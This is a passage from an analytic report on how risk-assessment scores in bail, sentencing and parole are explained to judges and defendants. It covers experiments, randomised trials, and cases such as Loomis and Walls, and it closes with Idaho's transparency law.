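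In Kim and colleagues' experiment, links to sources made people more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones, as explanations are supposed to do. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked on a link were correct 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had links but didn't click. Careful people may click more, so the links don't necessarily account for the whole difference. Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on a link. The sources were genuine and mostly accurate, which is far from guaranteed when a language model supplies them.

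People also accepted fewer wrong answers when the explanation contained a contradiction. Three of Theta's twelve explanations for wrong answers did. One included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, followed by populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America. People accepted 70% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations and 83% of those with consistent ones. The questions also differed, so the contradictions may not be the only cause. But the result suggests that if an editor or a better language model removes a contradiction from a narrative without correcting the answer, readers lose a clue that the answer is wrong.

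Lane and colleagues' mouse-tracking data are consistent with this. Evaluators who clicked more on a recommendation to fail an entry on objective grounds were more likely to overrule it, especially when it came with a rationale. Sceptical readers can test a rationale if it makes checkable claims. In an interview for Foster School of Business' *AI in the Driver's Seat?*, Boussioux says that questioning and verifying such output is a skill people can learn. Okoone reports that the team also suggested a narrative that gives reasons for both decisions. For a risk score, this would mean listing what lowered it as well as what raised it.

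A more useful paragraph about the invented defendant might read: "Of every 100 people with these answers, police rearrested about 80 and did not rearrest about 20. The tool counts a score of 50 or more as high. He is in the high band because he is under 23 and has three or more prior arrests. With only one of these, his score would be 40. The missed court date adds 10 points but does not change his band." The case number of each arrest would follow.

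A reader can still finish the paragraph in half a minute, but the software has to run the model on altered profiles to produce it, and someone has to connect the text to the court's records. If most readers behave like Kim and colleagues' participants, who ignored the links, they will ignore the case numbers too. A defence lawyer could still use the numbers to check the arrests, and would need to find only one that isn't his client's.

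## How judges use scores and explanations

Very few researchers have shown an explained risk score to a working judge. Yacoby and colleagues did so with eight state judges, four from a Mountain state and four from a Southwestern state. They all worked in districts that use the PSA, and had been judges for about 16 years on average. In video calls of about an hour, each judge thought aloud while setting release terms for a handful of invented defendants.

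The team modelled the defendants on real records from a county in Iowa. For each defendant, the judge saw the charge, the nine PSA answers, the scores and a recommended level of release from A (least restrictive) to F, and then made a decision. Next, the judge saw the counterfactuals in two boxes, one for changes that would have made the recommendation less restrictive and one for changes that would have made it more restrictive. The judge could then keep or revise the original decision.

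### Hypothetical changes taken for facts

At first, all eight judges thought the hypothetical changes were real. When a counterfactual replaced two missed hearings with one, a judge concluded that the defendant had missed only one. Another wanted to know more about a pending charge that didn't exist. Others got stuck because the record seemed to have become both better and worse, which couldn't have happened. When the researchers explained that nothing about the defendant had changed, one judge asked, "If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?", and the judges went back to their original decisions.

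The first four judges had only a short tutorial and some comprehension questions. The other four also saw a live presentation on what a counterfactual is and how a judge might use one. For example, a judge might learn that a defendant just under the age cut-off would get a lower risk level once he passed it, and could adjust the recommendation if she thought his age unimportant. These four could explain counterfactuals in their own words but still ignored them when deciding cases.

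Yacoby and colleagues point out that a judge who made this mistake in a real hearing, and detained someone because of a conviction that existed only in a counterfactual, would probably violate that person's right to due process.

They suspect that legal training is the cause. Law students learn to ask whether an injury would have happened "but for" something the defendant did. That question changes one action and keeps the person the same, whereas a PSA counterfactual changes the person's past to show how the tool works. A judge who expects a "but for" question will look for a fact about the defendant and won't find one.

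The study didn't test this idea, and legal training is probably not the whole explanation. Some online participants in Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment, who weren't judges, also called counterfactuals irrelevant. Timing may have mattered too, because the judges had already announced a decision when the counterfactuals appeared, and using one meant changing their minds in front of the researchers. They also had the nine answers behind a simple, familiar tool, so there was less left to explain than with a black box.

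One judge did see a use for counterfactuals. If a single change moved the recommendation by several levels, this judge would wonder about "the underlying math" and ask someone to explain it. The judge might also use a counterfactual to decide what to ask in court. For example, if the recommendation depended on an old missed hearing, the judge could ask the lawyers whether the defendant had been through treatment since then. Yacoby and colleagues suggest letting judges use the tool to test their own "what if" questions, which might suit this way of working better than a printed list.

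Eight judges are too few to show how common these reactions are, but their agreement is still informative. If half of all judges were willing to revise a decision because of a counterfactual, the chance that a random group of eight would include none of them is 1 in 256. However, the group wasn't random, because the team recruited by invitation and word of mouth. The team also tested only one layout, and a better design might have worked. The study does show that a method can be popular with researchers and seem intuitive but still confuse the experienced people it is meant for.

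### What judges say about the score itself

The interviews also covered the PSA without counterfactuals. Several judges said they paid little attention to the scores. They read the charge first, then scanned the nine answers for anything unusual. One judge said they never looked at the recommendations when deciding cases in court and thought the PSA "totally not valid" for domestic violence.

Yet some of the judges who stressed the details of the case also described following the tool, for reasons that don't require believing its recommendation is right. One accepted recommendations at either extreme and looked at the individual answers only for those in the middle. Another followed the recommendation for consistency when it was close to their own view. A third said the court had asked judges to go along with the tool because it was a pilot project. One of the researchers, who had attended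 the judges' training on the tool, remembered instead that judges were told they kept full discretion, but that nobody could evaluate the tool if they never followed it.

One judge objected that the PSA gave a new-arrest score of 2 to a young defendant who had only one charge. The judge seems to have read the 2 as a count of something the defendant had done. But being under 23 is worth two points by itself, and two points convert to a score of 2. Printing "under 23: 2 points" on the report would probably have cleared this up. It would also have explained the actual score, which these judges seemed to want more than a hypothetical explanation.

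Judges' accounts of their own reasoning are weak evidence of how they use risk scores. People tend to underestimate how much algorithmic advice affects them, and judges have a professional reason to play down its influence. Trials that give judges the score in only some cases provide better evidence.

### Why agreement does not prove trust

*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes the first randomised trial of this kind, which ran in Dane County, Wisconsin, from 2017 to 2019. Court staff calculated the PSA for every case but gave the report to the judge only if the case number was even. The judge then chose between cash bail and a signature bond, which is a signed promise to return to court. In every case the judge also had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest, and sometimes heard from the lawyers about the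 defendant's record, job and family.

The early results cover 1,891 people, and the report seems to have made almost no difference overall. The judge granted signature bonds in 705 of the 943 cases without a report and 705 of the 948 cases with one, or about 75% in each group.

In the trial analysed in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024), the judge saw the tool's report in half of the cases. The judge's decision matched the tool's recommendation in 75.5% of those cases, and in 70% of the cases where the judge did not see the recommendation. The 75.5% therefore doesn't measure how often the judge trusted the tool, because the report can account for a rise in agreement of only 5.6 percentage points, give or take about four.

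The judge's decisions often matched the tool's recommendations even without a report, because the judge and the tool used many of the same facts. Some matches were due to chance. If the judge had picked a quarter of defendants at random for cash bail, the decisions would have matched the recommendations about 57% of the time.

The figures also show that the report had more effect than the unchanged total suggests:

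| PSA recommendation | Cash bail when the judge had no report | Cash bail when the judge had the report |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | 89 of 599 (15%) | 70 of 613 (11%) |
| Cash bail | 149 of 344 (43%) | 173 of 335 (52%) |

The judge became more lenient with people the tool rated low-risk and stricter with those it rated high-risk, and the two changes cancelled out. A county that looked only at its overall rate of cash bail would have concluded that the judge ignored the report. Although the report influenced the judge's decisions, the judge rejected almost half of the recommendations for cash bail.

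A second trial, in Utah, shows even more clearly that an agreement rate can't measure trust. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports on 9,855 cases from four counties. Judges made the first decision about release from paper files, without a hearing, and the researchers randomly chose which defendants' files would include the PSA report. Judges agreed with the tool in about 48% of cases with the report and 42% without it. The Dane County judge, without the report, agreed with the tool far more often than Utah judges who had read it.

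The difference comes mainly from what the judges would have done without the recommendations. The Dane County judge was usually more lenient than the recommendations, while the Utah judges were much harsher. In Utah, the PSA recommended release without cash bail in about two-thirds of cases. Judges followed that recommendation 20% of the time when they couldn't see it and 28% when they could. Seeing the report therefore did change judges' decisions, but most people recommended for release without cash bail still had to pay.

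### Following a score that is wrong

It is hard to check in a real court whether a score improves a judge's decisions. Requiring cash bail is a mistake if the defendant would have returned to court on a signature bond, but nobody can observe what that defendant would have done. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem.

Ben-Michael and colleagues found a way around it for comparing judges with and without a tool. Counting in shares of all defendants,

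unnecessary cash bail = (all who would return on a signature bond) − (those released on a signature bond who did return)

The first quantity on the right is unknown, but it should be the same in both halves of the trial, apart from chance, because case numbers determined who got a report. Subtracting one half from the other therefore removes it, leaving only people whose behaviour the court recorded.

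In the published counts for missed hearings, for example, 51.6% of all defendants got a signature bond and came to court without the report, compared with 51.1% with it. Unnecessary cash bail therefore rose by about half a percentage point. The share who got a signature bond and missed a hearing rose from 23.1% to 23.3%. Together, the judge's two kinds of mistake rose by about 0.8 percentage points, which is negligible in a trial of this size.

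Ben-Michael and colleagues likewise found no significant change in the judge's accuracy in their full analysis. This is fairly good evidence against a large benefit or harm, but weaker evidence against a small one. On the raw counts, the margin of error is about seven points either way, so an improvement of a few points could have gone undetected.

They could also put bounds on how well the tool would have done alone, although no court had let it decide a case. For missed hearings and violent offences, it would have made significantly more mistakes than the judge, mostly by requiring cash bail from people who didn't need it. The county's release matrix may be partly at fault, since it recommended cash bail for 36% of defendants, while the judge required it from only 25%.

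These results don't suggest that over-reliance is widespread. In their review, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk tools have had modest effects at most, and that there is no sign in the available evidence that judges use them as a substitute for thought. They cite Stevenson and Doleac's study of Virginia, which introduced a risk tool for sentencing in 2003. The influence of the tool's recommendations fell over time, but it should have grown if judges had become lazier as they got used to the tool.

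But an average can hide individual cases of over-reliance. In the Dane County trial, the judge required cash bail more often when the tool recommended it, and some of the additional defendants probably didn't need it. The trial's data can't show which ones. The trial also didn't include a check of the answers behind each score, so it can't show whether the judge would have noticed a clerk's mistake.

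People can disagree even about what counts as a wrong decision. In their headline accuracy figure, Ben-Michael and colleagues count one unnecessary cash bail as equal to one missed hearing or offence. In the Utah study, Imai and colleagues instead varied the weights. The more harm they assumed cash bail itself does, the better the decisions made with the PSA looked, because judges with the report required cash bail less often. Someone who cares mainly about preventing offences could reach a different conclusion from the same records.

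A risk score doesn't show whether bail would help. Two people may each have a 40% risk of rearrest if released. Cash bail might prevent one from offending but make no difference to the other, or even make things worse by causing him to lose his job. A judge who follows an accurate score could still impose bail on the wrong person, and a better explanation of the score wouldn't prevent that.

### Following the score for some defendants only

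Judges can also follow a score selectively, for instance by accepting high scores for one group and overlooking them for another.

Yacoby and colleagues summarize several studies, including Albright's of bail decisions in Kentucky and Stevenson and Doleac's of sentencing in Virginia, as showing that risk tools increased racial disparities because judges responded to recommendations more punitively when the defendant was black.

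According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's account of the Virginia study, age, marital status, employment and race all predicted when judges would depart from the tool's advice. Judges departed towards longer sentences for black defendants, while the other characteristics were associated with more lenient sentences. This pattern is consistent with racial bias but doesn't prove it, because judges may know things about a case that differ between groups on average and aren't in the researchers' data.

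The evidence from elsewhere is mixed. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also describe a review of 21 articles that found little sign of tools affecting racial groups differently, though the reviewers considered few of the studies good. In Dane County, Imai and colleagues found no substantial effect on racial differences in the judge's decisions. They did find what they call only suggestive evidence of a difference by sex, although the PSA doesn't use it. The share of women who got a signature bond was 79% without the report and 84% with it, while the share of men went from 74% to 72%. The data included only 400 women, so such differences could easily be due to chance.

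A judge may be right to depart from a score, because the judge may have relevant information that the tool lacks. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang examined when this is so by studying 62 judges whose cases had been assigned at random, so that no judge simply had easier defendants. When judges overrode the tool's recommendations, some did better than the tool and others did worse.

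The researchers then collected facts from the case files that the tool hadn't used. Both groups of judges used this extra information, but the more successful judges chose it better. They were significantly less likely to release people when the case had aggravating circumstances or involved violence against an adult. The less successful judges were more likely to jail people with an address in another state, which was not a particularly good predictor of trouble. The sample is small, and other explanations might fit the same files.

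This finding matters for the design of explanations because a judge who wants to weigh other facts alongside a score needs to know what the score already includes. Otherwise the judge may count the same fact twice, as Green and Chen's participants did. A judge can easily see from the PSA's public table that an out-of-state address isn't an input, but can't tell whether a secret formula includes unemployment.

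### How the design of a trial affects judges

Researchers usually assume that seeing a score in one case of an experiment doesn't affect how the judge uses the score in the next. Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, argue that this assumption is unlikely to hold. A judge who gets a report for only half of the cases may largely ignore it in order to treat everyone the same way, but might rely on it much more if it came with every case.

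Their first model makes the judge's readiness to follow a score depend on how often scores have appeared before:

probability of following = b + a × (share of earlier cases that had a score)

The probability applies only when the tool's recommendation differs from the decision the judge would otherwise make. The judge's initial readiness to follow the tool is b, and a is how much familiarity adds to it. Suppose b is 0.2 and a is 0.4, and the tool recommends a stricter decision than the judge would make in 30 of every 100 cases. In a trial that shows scores for half of the cases, the judge follows the tool with a probability of 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.4, so the score changes the decision in 12 of every 100 cases that have one. If the court later provides a score in every case, the probability rises to 0.6 and the score changes 18 decisions per 100 cases. The trial would have underestimated the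 effect of full use by a third.

Other assumptions can lead to the opposite error. In Raji and Liu's second model, judges respond less as they see more high-risk warnings, perhaps because the court can supervise only so many people. A trial that shows judges half the scores also shows them half the warnings, so it overestimates the effect of showing every score. In a third model, judges lose trust when they see the tool make mistakes. That model is harder to apply to bail, because a judge who detains someone never learns whether a high score was wrong.

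To see how much this might matter, Raji and Liu took the data from Dane County, where they say a single judge had decided all the cases, and simulated several judges with different shares of scored cases. The estimated effect of the score on decisions changed by up to ten times for non-white women and hardly at all for white men. The trial included only 154 non-white women, so the estimate for that group is easily changed. The models also determined how the simulated judges behaved, so the exercise shows that the problem could be serious but provides no evidence that the real judge behaved this way.

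Imai and colleagues checked whether the report in one case affected decisions in others and found no significant effect. Raji and Liu reply that this check only considers the order of the cases. The judge would have seen reports in half of the cases whatever their order, so the check couldn't detect an effect of the overall share of cases with reports.

One solution is to give some judges a score in every case and other judges none. Such a trial would need many judges, because differences between a few judges could hide the effect of the score.

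### Scores without explanations

In both trials the researchers varied whether the judge got a report, which contained the scores, the nine answers and the recommended conditions. In Utah it also listed the past events behind each answer. When Utah judges released more people, they may have been responding to the scores, the recommendation, or a summary of the record they would otherwise have had to look up. The last possibility is quite plausible, because some of the judges in the interviews said they valued the nine answers more than the scores.

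The trials therefore can't show whether explaining a score makes judges more likely to follow it, or better at noticing when it is wrong. The experiments with lists of inputs, counterfactuals and narratives used lay people or evaluators in other fields, and the only judges who saw counterfactuals were the eight in Yacoby and colleagues' interviews. The PSA is also unsuitable for studying misleading explanations, because its points table leaves little that an explanation could get wrong.

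A trial could test how explanations affect judges' use of scores by giving every judge the same score and randomly choosing which reports also include an explanation. To measure over-reliance, researchers would have to identify cases where the score was wrong, for example by having someone check every answer against court records afterwards. A cheap first trial could compare scores with and without the list of answers, since courts already print the list.

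### Judges as black boxes

Defenders of risk scores often reply that judges are opaque too. No one can inspect the weight a judge gives to age or a missed hearing, so it may seem unfair to demand that a machine's weights be open to inspection.

Research on judges supports much of this complaint. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a 1975 study by Ebbesen and Konecni in which judges said they considered many factors when setting bail but seemed to rely almost entirely on the prosecutor's recommendation. In an experiment by Dhami and Ayton, a rule with only two factors best described how about three-quarters of the participants decided bail cases.

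Judges are also inconsistent. Kleinberg and colleagues compared bail decisions in New York City with the predictions of a machine-learning model. Judges released people with a predicted 75% risk at almost the same rate as people with a 48% risk. They tended to be too lenient with high-risk people who faced a minor charge and too strict with low-risk people who faced a serious one. A formula trained to imitate the judges did better at reducing crime than the judges, presumably because it kept their general habits without the inconsistencies.

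In *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (August 2026), Manchanda, Chen and colleagues tried to write down the rules that individual judges follow. Their data covered 22,361 cases from Harris County, Texas, in which 21 magistrates decided whether to release people on a personal bond, without payment, or to require a secured one. For each magistrate, the team used software to find all the small decision trees that predicted the magistrate's decisions about equally well. Each tree is a short series of yes-or-no questions about matters such as age, earlier warrants and pending cases.

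The team first removed every case that none of a magistrate's good trees could predict, about 18% of the total. For 17 of the 21 magistrates, one small tree then matched at least 85% of the remaining decisions. Removing these cases makes it much easier to conclude that simple rules fit. A tree that is right about 85% of the remaining 82% accounts for roughly 70% of all the decisions. Before the removal, the best tree was right less than 80% of the time for 12 of the 21 magistrates.

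The team removed these cases because they read the paperwork for 100 of them and found that each involved an error on a form, charges in another county, or a detail missing from the database. In one, the defendant said he had missed court because he was in custody elsewhere. Two others were family assaults of the same legal class, but one was much more brutal, and only the defendant in the less brutal one was released on a personal bond. People want judges to notice facts like these. Treating the cases as noise makes sense when cleaning data, but they are also evidence that the magistrates took account of facts that a short rule couldn't.

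The magistrates' rules also differed. Given two similar cases, the same magistrate made the same decision 76% of the time, while two different magistrates agreed only about 55% of the time. Manchanda and colleagues compare the 55% to random guessing, but magistrates refused a personal bond in 82.5% of all cases, and two magistrates refusing at random at that rate would agree about 71% of the time. The lower agreement suggests that some magistrates were far more lenient than others, unless the way the team sampled the cases affected it. Some of the disagreement may also reflect real differences between defendants, because the cases were similar but not identical.

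A tree fitted to a magistrate's decisions is a surrogate model, with the usual weaknesses. Race was among the 15 most important inputs for 12 of the 21 magistrates. This is a good reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove that those magistrates took race into account, any more than ProPublica's regression proved that COMPAS did. Rudin, who criticised ProPublica's regression on these grounds, co-wrote the study.

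The same comparison weakens the argument that a secret formula is acceptable because judges are opaque too. With the owner's permission, an expert can rerun a tool on the same profile with only the age changed. Nobody can run that test on a magistrate, who will remember the first hearing. But a magistrate can write down why a case was unusual, as those in Harris County did, while a tool can't take account of facts that nobody entered. A published formula and a judge who gives reasons make up for some of each other's weaknesses. If the formula is secret, nobody in the courtroom can check the score the judge has to work with.

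## How a defendant can check and contest a score

A defendant who wants to contest a score may need five kinds of information. The answers on file are a sensible place to start, because he can check them himself.

| What he needs | What it would tell him | What a local explanation supplies |
|---|---|---|
| The answers entered | Whether the facts about him are right | Some of them, but a short list of reasons can leave out the wrong one |
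| The weights | How much a wrong answer changed his raw score | The effect of one correction, if someone reruns the model |
| The comparison group | Whether that change affected his rank | Nothing about who is in the group |
| The validation study | How often the tool is wrong about people like him | Nothing |
| The cut-offs | Whether his band would change, and who decided where it begins | Which changes would cross a cut-off, but not why it is there |

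Not every tool has all five. The PSA, for example, has no comparison group because its points convert directly into scores. With COMPAS, a defendant may need several of the five to show that one mistake mattered.

Suppose a prisoner has a raw score of 1.2, and a wrong answer accounts for 0.3 of it. In one comparison group, raw scores between 0.8 and 1.0 get a rank of 7 and those between 1.0 and 1.3 get an 8. Correcting the answer would lower his raw score to 0.9 and his rank from 8 (high) to 7 (medium). In another comparison group, all raw scores from 0.7 to 1.3 get an 8, so the correction wouldn't change his rank. Even if he knew the answer's weight, he would need to know his comparison group to tell whether the correction would lower his rank.

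### Glenn Rodríguez and question 19

A New York parole board turned down Glenn Rodríguez in 2016 and explained that COMPAS had ranked him as high risk. Rebecca Wexler, a legal scholar who studies trade secrets in criminal cases, told his story in *Code of Silence* (Washington Monthly, 2017). Twenty-six years after a crime that left an employee dead, Rodríguez had a job and a place to stay waiting for him. He had trained service dogs for wounded veterans, volunteered for a youth programme for eleven years, and gone a decade without a disciplinary infraction. Neither he nor the board knew how the company behind COMPAS had calculated his score.

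Rodríguez found that the staff member who ran his assessment had answered "yes" to question 19 when the right answer was "no". Wexler points out that a prisoner normally can't tell whether such an error affected his score, because he doesn't know the weights. But Rodríguez had been in prison so long that he knew men with similar backgrounds, who showed him their COMPAS results. One of them had the same answers as he did except on question 19.

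He had in effect built a counterfactual explanation by hand, with another prisoner as the altered profile. According to Wexler, this let him show both that the mistake existed and that it was significant. The method works only if the other prisoner's answers are right and both reports use the same comparison group and version of the tool. A defendant who has spent one night in jail is also unlikely to know anyone whose record matches his.

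Even with this evidence, Wexler writes, nobody could hear his challenge while the tool's details stayed secret. Rerunning the tool once with the corrected answer would have shown whether and how much the mistake changed his score, without revealing the rest of the formula.

### *State v. Loomis*

The Wisconsin Supreme Court decided the best-known legal challenge to a secret score in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). Prosecutors said Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it, but pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. The report prepared for his sentencing included COMPAS scores, which were high on all three scales (pretrial, general and violent). The report warned that the scores weren't meant to determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long.

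The trial judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history, his record under supervision and the risk assessment. He imposed two consecutive sentences totaling six years in confinement and five under supervision.

Loomis argued that the use of COMPAS had violated his right to due process in three ways:

- He had a right to a sentence based on accurate information, and the company's secrecy kept him from checking the scores.
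- He had a right to an individualized sentence, but COMPAS predicts from data about groups.
- COMPAS took his sex into account.

On accuracy, the court replied that the defendant had received the same report as the judge. The report listed 21 questions about his record with the answers, such as 12 earlier arrests, and he could have disputed any of the answers. He could also have used other facts about himself to argue that the scores were wrong.

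This covers little beyond the first item in the table, and it may not cover all of that, since Northpointe's 2012 guide lists more than 21 items behind each recidivism score. If the version used on Loomis was similar, some of the answers that affected his scores were not among the 21. Arguing from other facts that he was a low risk would not check whether the tool had calculated his risk correctly.

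Loomis's argument about sex shows how little anyone in the courtroom knew about COMPAS. The state said the corrections department used sex only to compare each person with a norm group of the same sex. Loomis said nobody knew exactly how COMPAS used sex, and suspected that it counted as a risk factor in itself. The court didn't settle the question, but held that using sex made the scores more accurate and that Loomis hadn't shown that the judge relied on his sex at sentencing.

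The court unanimously upheld the sentence but limited how judges may use COMPAS. They may consider the scores, but may not use them to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be. The scores also can't be the deciding factor in whether someone can be safely supervised in the community, and the judge must name other factors that independently support the sentence. equivant's own announcement, *Wisconsin vs. Loomis*, presents the ruling as an affirmation of COMPAS, though it quotes the condition that courts use the tool properly.

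### Warnings without a number

The court also required every sentencing report with COMPAS scores to list these limits and five warnings:

- The company has used its trade secrets to avoid disclosing how it weighs factors and calculates scores.
- The scores identify groups of high-risk offenders, not a particular high-risk individual.
- Some studies have raised questions about whether COMPAS rates minority offenders as high risk disproportionately often.
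- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody has completed a validation study for Wisconsin. Such tools need constant monitoring and updating.
- COMPAS was meant for corrections staff making decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

Critics usually object that judges can't work out from these warnings how far to discount a score. A judge who reads them next to an 8 out of 10 can't know whether to treat it as a 7, treat it as a 4 or ignore it. Sometimes it is unclear even whether to adjust the score up or down, because a Wisconsin comparison group could raise one person's rank and lower another's.

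The warnings mostly list information the judge doesn't have. Figures would have been more useful, such as the rearrest rates for each band in New York's study of people on probation. The Wisconsin Supreme Court cited that study for its favourable conclusion about accuracy, but didn't require reports to include error rates from any state. It did expect officials to update the warnings as new research appeared, so they could eventually replace one with figures from a Wisconsin validation study.

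Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, wanted judges to explain the tool's relevance, strengths and weaknesses on the record. This would have given appeal courts more to review, but judges can't explain details of the tool that nobody has disclosed. Abrahamson wrote that her court had repeatedly asked the lawyers how COMPAS worked and got few answers. The court had also refused, over her dissent, to let Northpointe file a brief.

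Chief Justice Patience Roggensack, who also agreed with the result, wrote that a judge may consider COMPAS but would violate due process by relying on it. It is hard to see how a defendant could prove which one a judge had done. The trial judge said after the sentencing that he would have imposed the same sentence without the scores, and the court accepted this. He may have been right, but a judge's own account is weak evidence. *Weaponization of Trade Secret Law* (2024) quotes Loomis's petition to the US Supreme Court, in which he argued that the trial court had used the assessment "as a basis for incarcerating" him. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

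Under *Loomis*, a defendant receives part of an individual explanation, the answers printed on his report. The judge receives a list of gaps in the systemic explanation, but the ruling doesn't require anyone to fill them.

### *State v. Walls*: the answers and their points

A year later, John Keith Walls had more success in Kansas. He had pleaded no contest to making a criminal threat, and the sentencing guidelines called for probation. The LSI-R (Level of Service Inventory-Revised), a risk assessment tool, rated him as high risk, so the judge assigned him to community corrections instead of ordinary court supervision. Walls objected that he had no violent record and no alcohol or drug problem. His lawyer asked for the complete assessment but got only the cover page, which gave total scores for general topics.

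In *State v. Walls* (2017), the Kansas Court of Appeals held that Walls's lawyer was entitled to see all the questions in his risk assessment, his answers, and the number of points for each. State law already required courts to share presentence reports with the defence, and the assessment was part of that report. The trial judge had treated the assessment as exempt because he thought "diagnostic reports" meant medical ones.

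The appeal judges also found a due process violation. Under Kansas law, a court could send someone to community corrections only if the LSI-R rated them at least a moderate risk. The trial judge therefore had to rely on the score, and Walls had no chance to challenge its accuracy. In *Loomis*, by contrast, the court could say that the score hadn't been decisive. The more a decision formally depends on a score, the stronger the defendant's claim to see how staff arrived at it.

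The Kansas Court of Appeals sent the case back for a new sentencing, but excluded proprietary material from its order because Walls hadn't asked for any. The ruling therefore provides for an explanation of the individual score but not of the tool as a whole. With the points for each answer, a lawyer can look for mistakes and see how much each mistake added to the total. The points don't show whether the tool works well in Kansas or why a particular total counts as high risk. The court also didn't designate the opinion for publication, which limits its value as precedent.

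Access doesn't guarantee a different result either. In a later Kansas case, *State v. Stone*, a defendant contested her LSI-R assessment and her placement with community corrections, but the appeal court upheld her sentence.

### *Flores v. Stanford*: the formula, but not for the prisoners

The most extensive disclosure came in a lawsuit against New York's parole board by prisoners serving potential life sentences for crimes they had committed before they turned 18. The constitution entitles such prisoners to a realistic chance of release if they have matured, and the plaintiffs suspected that COMPAS counted their youth against them. One of them, L'Mani Delima, was convicted at 13. By 26 he had been refused parole three times and had a high score for violent felonies.

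Northpointe had already disclosed that age was an input, but not how much weight it had. In February 2021 the court ordered the company to hand over its norm group data and the regression models behind the general and violent recidivism scores. Loomis never got either of these, which appear in the table as the comparison group and the weights.

Northpointe then tried to stop the plaintiffs' expert, Cynthia Rudin, from seeing the material. Rudin had spent years trying to reconstruct COMPAS from outside and had said publicly that there should be no business model for it. In *Flores v. Stanford* (2021), Magistrate Judge Judith McCarthy of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York called some of Rudin's comments troubling but let her review the material. The lawyers couldn't understand it without an expert, Rudin had never worked for a competitor, and she had promised under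 oath to obey the court's restrictions.

Under those severe restrictions, Rudin could see the material only on paper and could not copy, scan or manipulate it, or use it in her other work. Someone can read the weight for age off a printed formula, but analysing a large dataset on paper would be very hard. The lawyers and Rudin also couldn't discuss the material with the plaintiffs, so Delima himself could not learn how COMPAS had treated his age.

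The order therefore gives a systemic explanation to a small group of lawyers and an expert, but it gives the prisoners no individual explanation and doesn't help other defendants with COMPAS scores. It also doesn't settle the public dispute over how COMPAS uses age, because Rudin can't publish what she reads.

A better explanation of the scores might not have helped most of these plaintiffs. Only Delima had a high score on the scales in question, and the board had refused the others parole despite favourable scores. New York's rules require the board to give an individual reason when it departs from a score, and that reason may be more useful to a prisoner with a low score than the formula.

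The lawsuit hasn't produced a ruling on whether the use of COMPAS was constitutional. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary of *Flores v. Stanford*, the court told the parties in February 2023 to discuss a settlement and declined for the time being to let the plaintiffs represent a wider class. The parties were in mediation that May, and the Clearinghouse still lists the case as ongoing.

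### The argument over trade secrets

Vendors argue that their product is the formula and the data behind it. If a competitor obtained them, the company would lose the benefit of its investment, and fewer companies would develop such tools. Northpointe told the New York court that giving Rudin access would threaten its "very existence". It was particularly worried that she would be unable to keep what she learned out of her public campaign against COMPAS.

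Wexler argues in *Life, Liberty, and Trade Secrets* that courts should not recognise a special privilege for trade secrets in criminal cases, calling it "harmful, ahistorical, and unnecessary". The New York order supports the claim that the privilege is unnecessary. McCarthy noted that federal law gives trade secrets no absolute protection from disclosure, and that courts in civil cases routinely let lawyers and experts see them under a protective order. If a company suing a competitor can have the competitor's formula examined on these terms, it is hard to justify giving less access to someone whose liberty is at stake. Yet a 2017 opinion piece about Rodríguez, reposted by the AI Incident Database, complained that developers often refuse disclosure even under a protective order.

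The claim that secrecy encourages better tools is also doubtful. Ram (2018) argues in *Innovating Criminal Justice* that developers can design good tools without secrecy. The PSA is a good example, though a vendor could fairly reply that few developers have the philanthropic funding it had.

Nobody has properly tested whether the COMPAS models qualify as trade secrets. The plaintiffs in New York were willing to assume that they did. At the hearing they suggested that the company had already published the inputs, but McCarthy rejected the argument because they raised it too late.

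Protective orders serve vendors better than defendants. The plaintiffs sued in March 2018 and waited three and a half years for permission for their expert to see the formula. That delay may be acceptable in a lawsuit about a whole parole system, but a defendant in a bail hearing needs an answer the same day. He also needs to discuss it with his lawyer, because he is the one who knows whether the facts are right. An interpretable model with published weights avoids both problems.

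Some challenges are mainly about how a tool was developed, not its formula. EPIC (2022) supported a different prisoner named Rodriguez in a parole case involving another tool, the LS/CMI. It argued that nothing indicated the developers had considered people sentenced to life in prison as juveniles, so the tool's predictions were unlikely to be accurate for them. Testing that argument requires the validation study and records of how the developers built the tool, which even a perfect explanation of the prisoner's own score couldn't replace.

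### Idaho's transparency law

In 2019 Idaho became the first state with a law specifically on the transparency of pretrial risk tools, according to EPIC's *Idaho Enacts Law Requiring Transparency in Pre-Trial Risk Assessments* (2019). Section 19-1910 of the Idaho Code's *Pretrial Risk Assessment Tools* (2019) has three main rules:

- The public may inspect, audit and test everything the developer used to build or validate the tool, along with records and written policies on its use.
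- If a court has considered a tool, or an expert witness has relied on one, the parties may review all the calculations and data behind the defendant's score.
- Developers and users may not invoke trade secrets to block disclosure of this material in a case.

Idaho grants both systemic and individual explanations. Under the first rule, a university or a defenders' association can study the validation data in advance, without the pressure of an imminent hearing. Under the second, a defendant can check his own answers and arithmetic. The third keeps a vendor from blocking either kind of explanation, as Northpointe tried to do in New York.

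In Law360's *The Criminal Justice System's Algorithms Need Transparency*, the law's sponsor explains that he drew on Wexler's suggestions, and that the first version of his bill would also have required proof that a tool was free of bias before any court used it. That requirement would have been hard to apply, because a tool usually can't satisfy every measure of fairness at once. The transparency rules leave it to researchers and lawyers to find the differences between groups and argue about them.

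The section is still in the 2026 edition of the Idaho Code, but it covers only pretrial tools. A prisoner in Rodríguez's position, or a defendant in Loomis's, would need a different law. The right to inspect also covers only records that exist, so if a county has never compared its scores with later arrests, its files won't show the tool's error rates there.

### Europe: a ruling about credit scores

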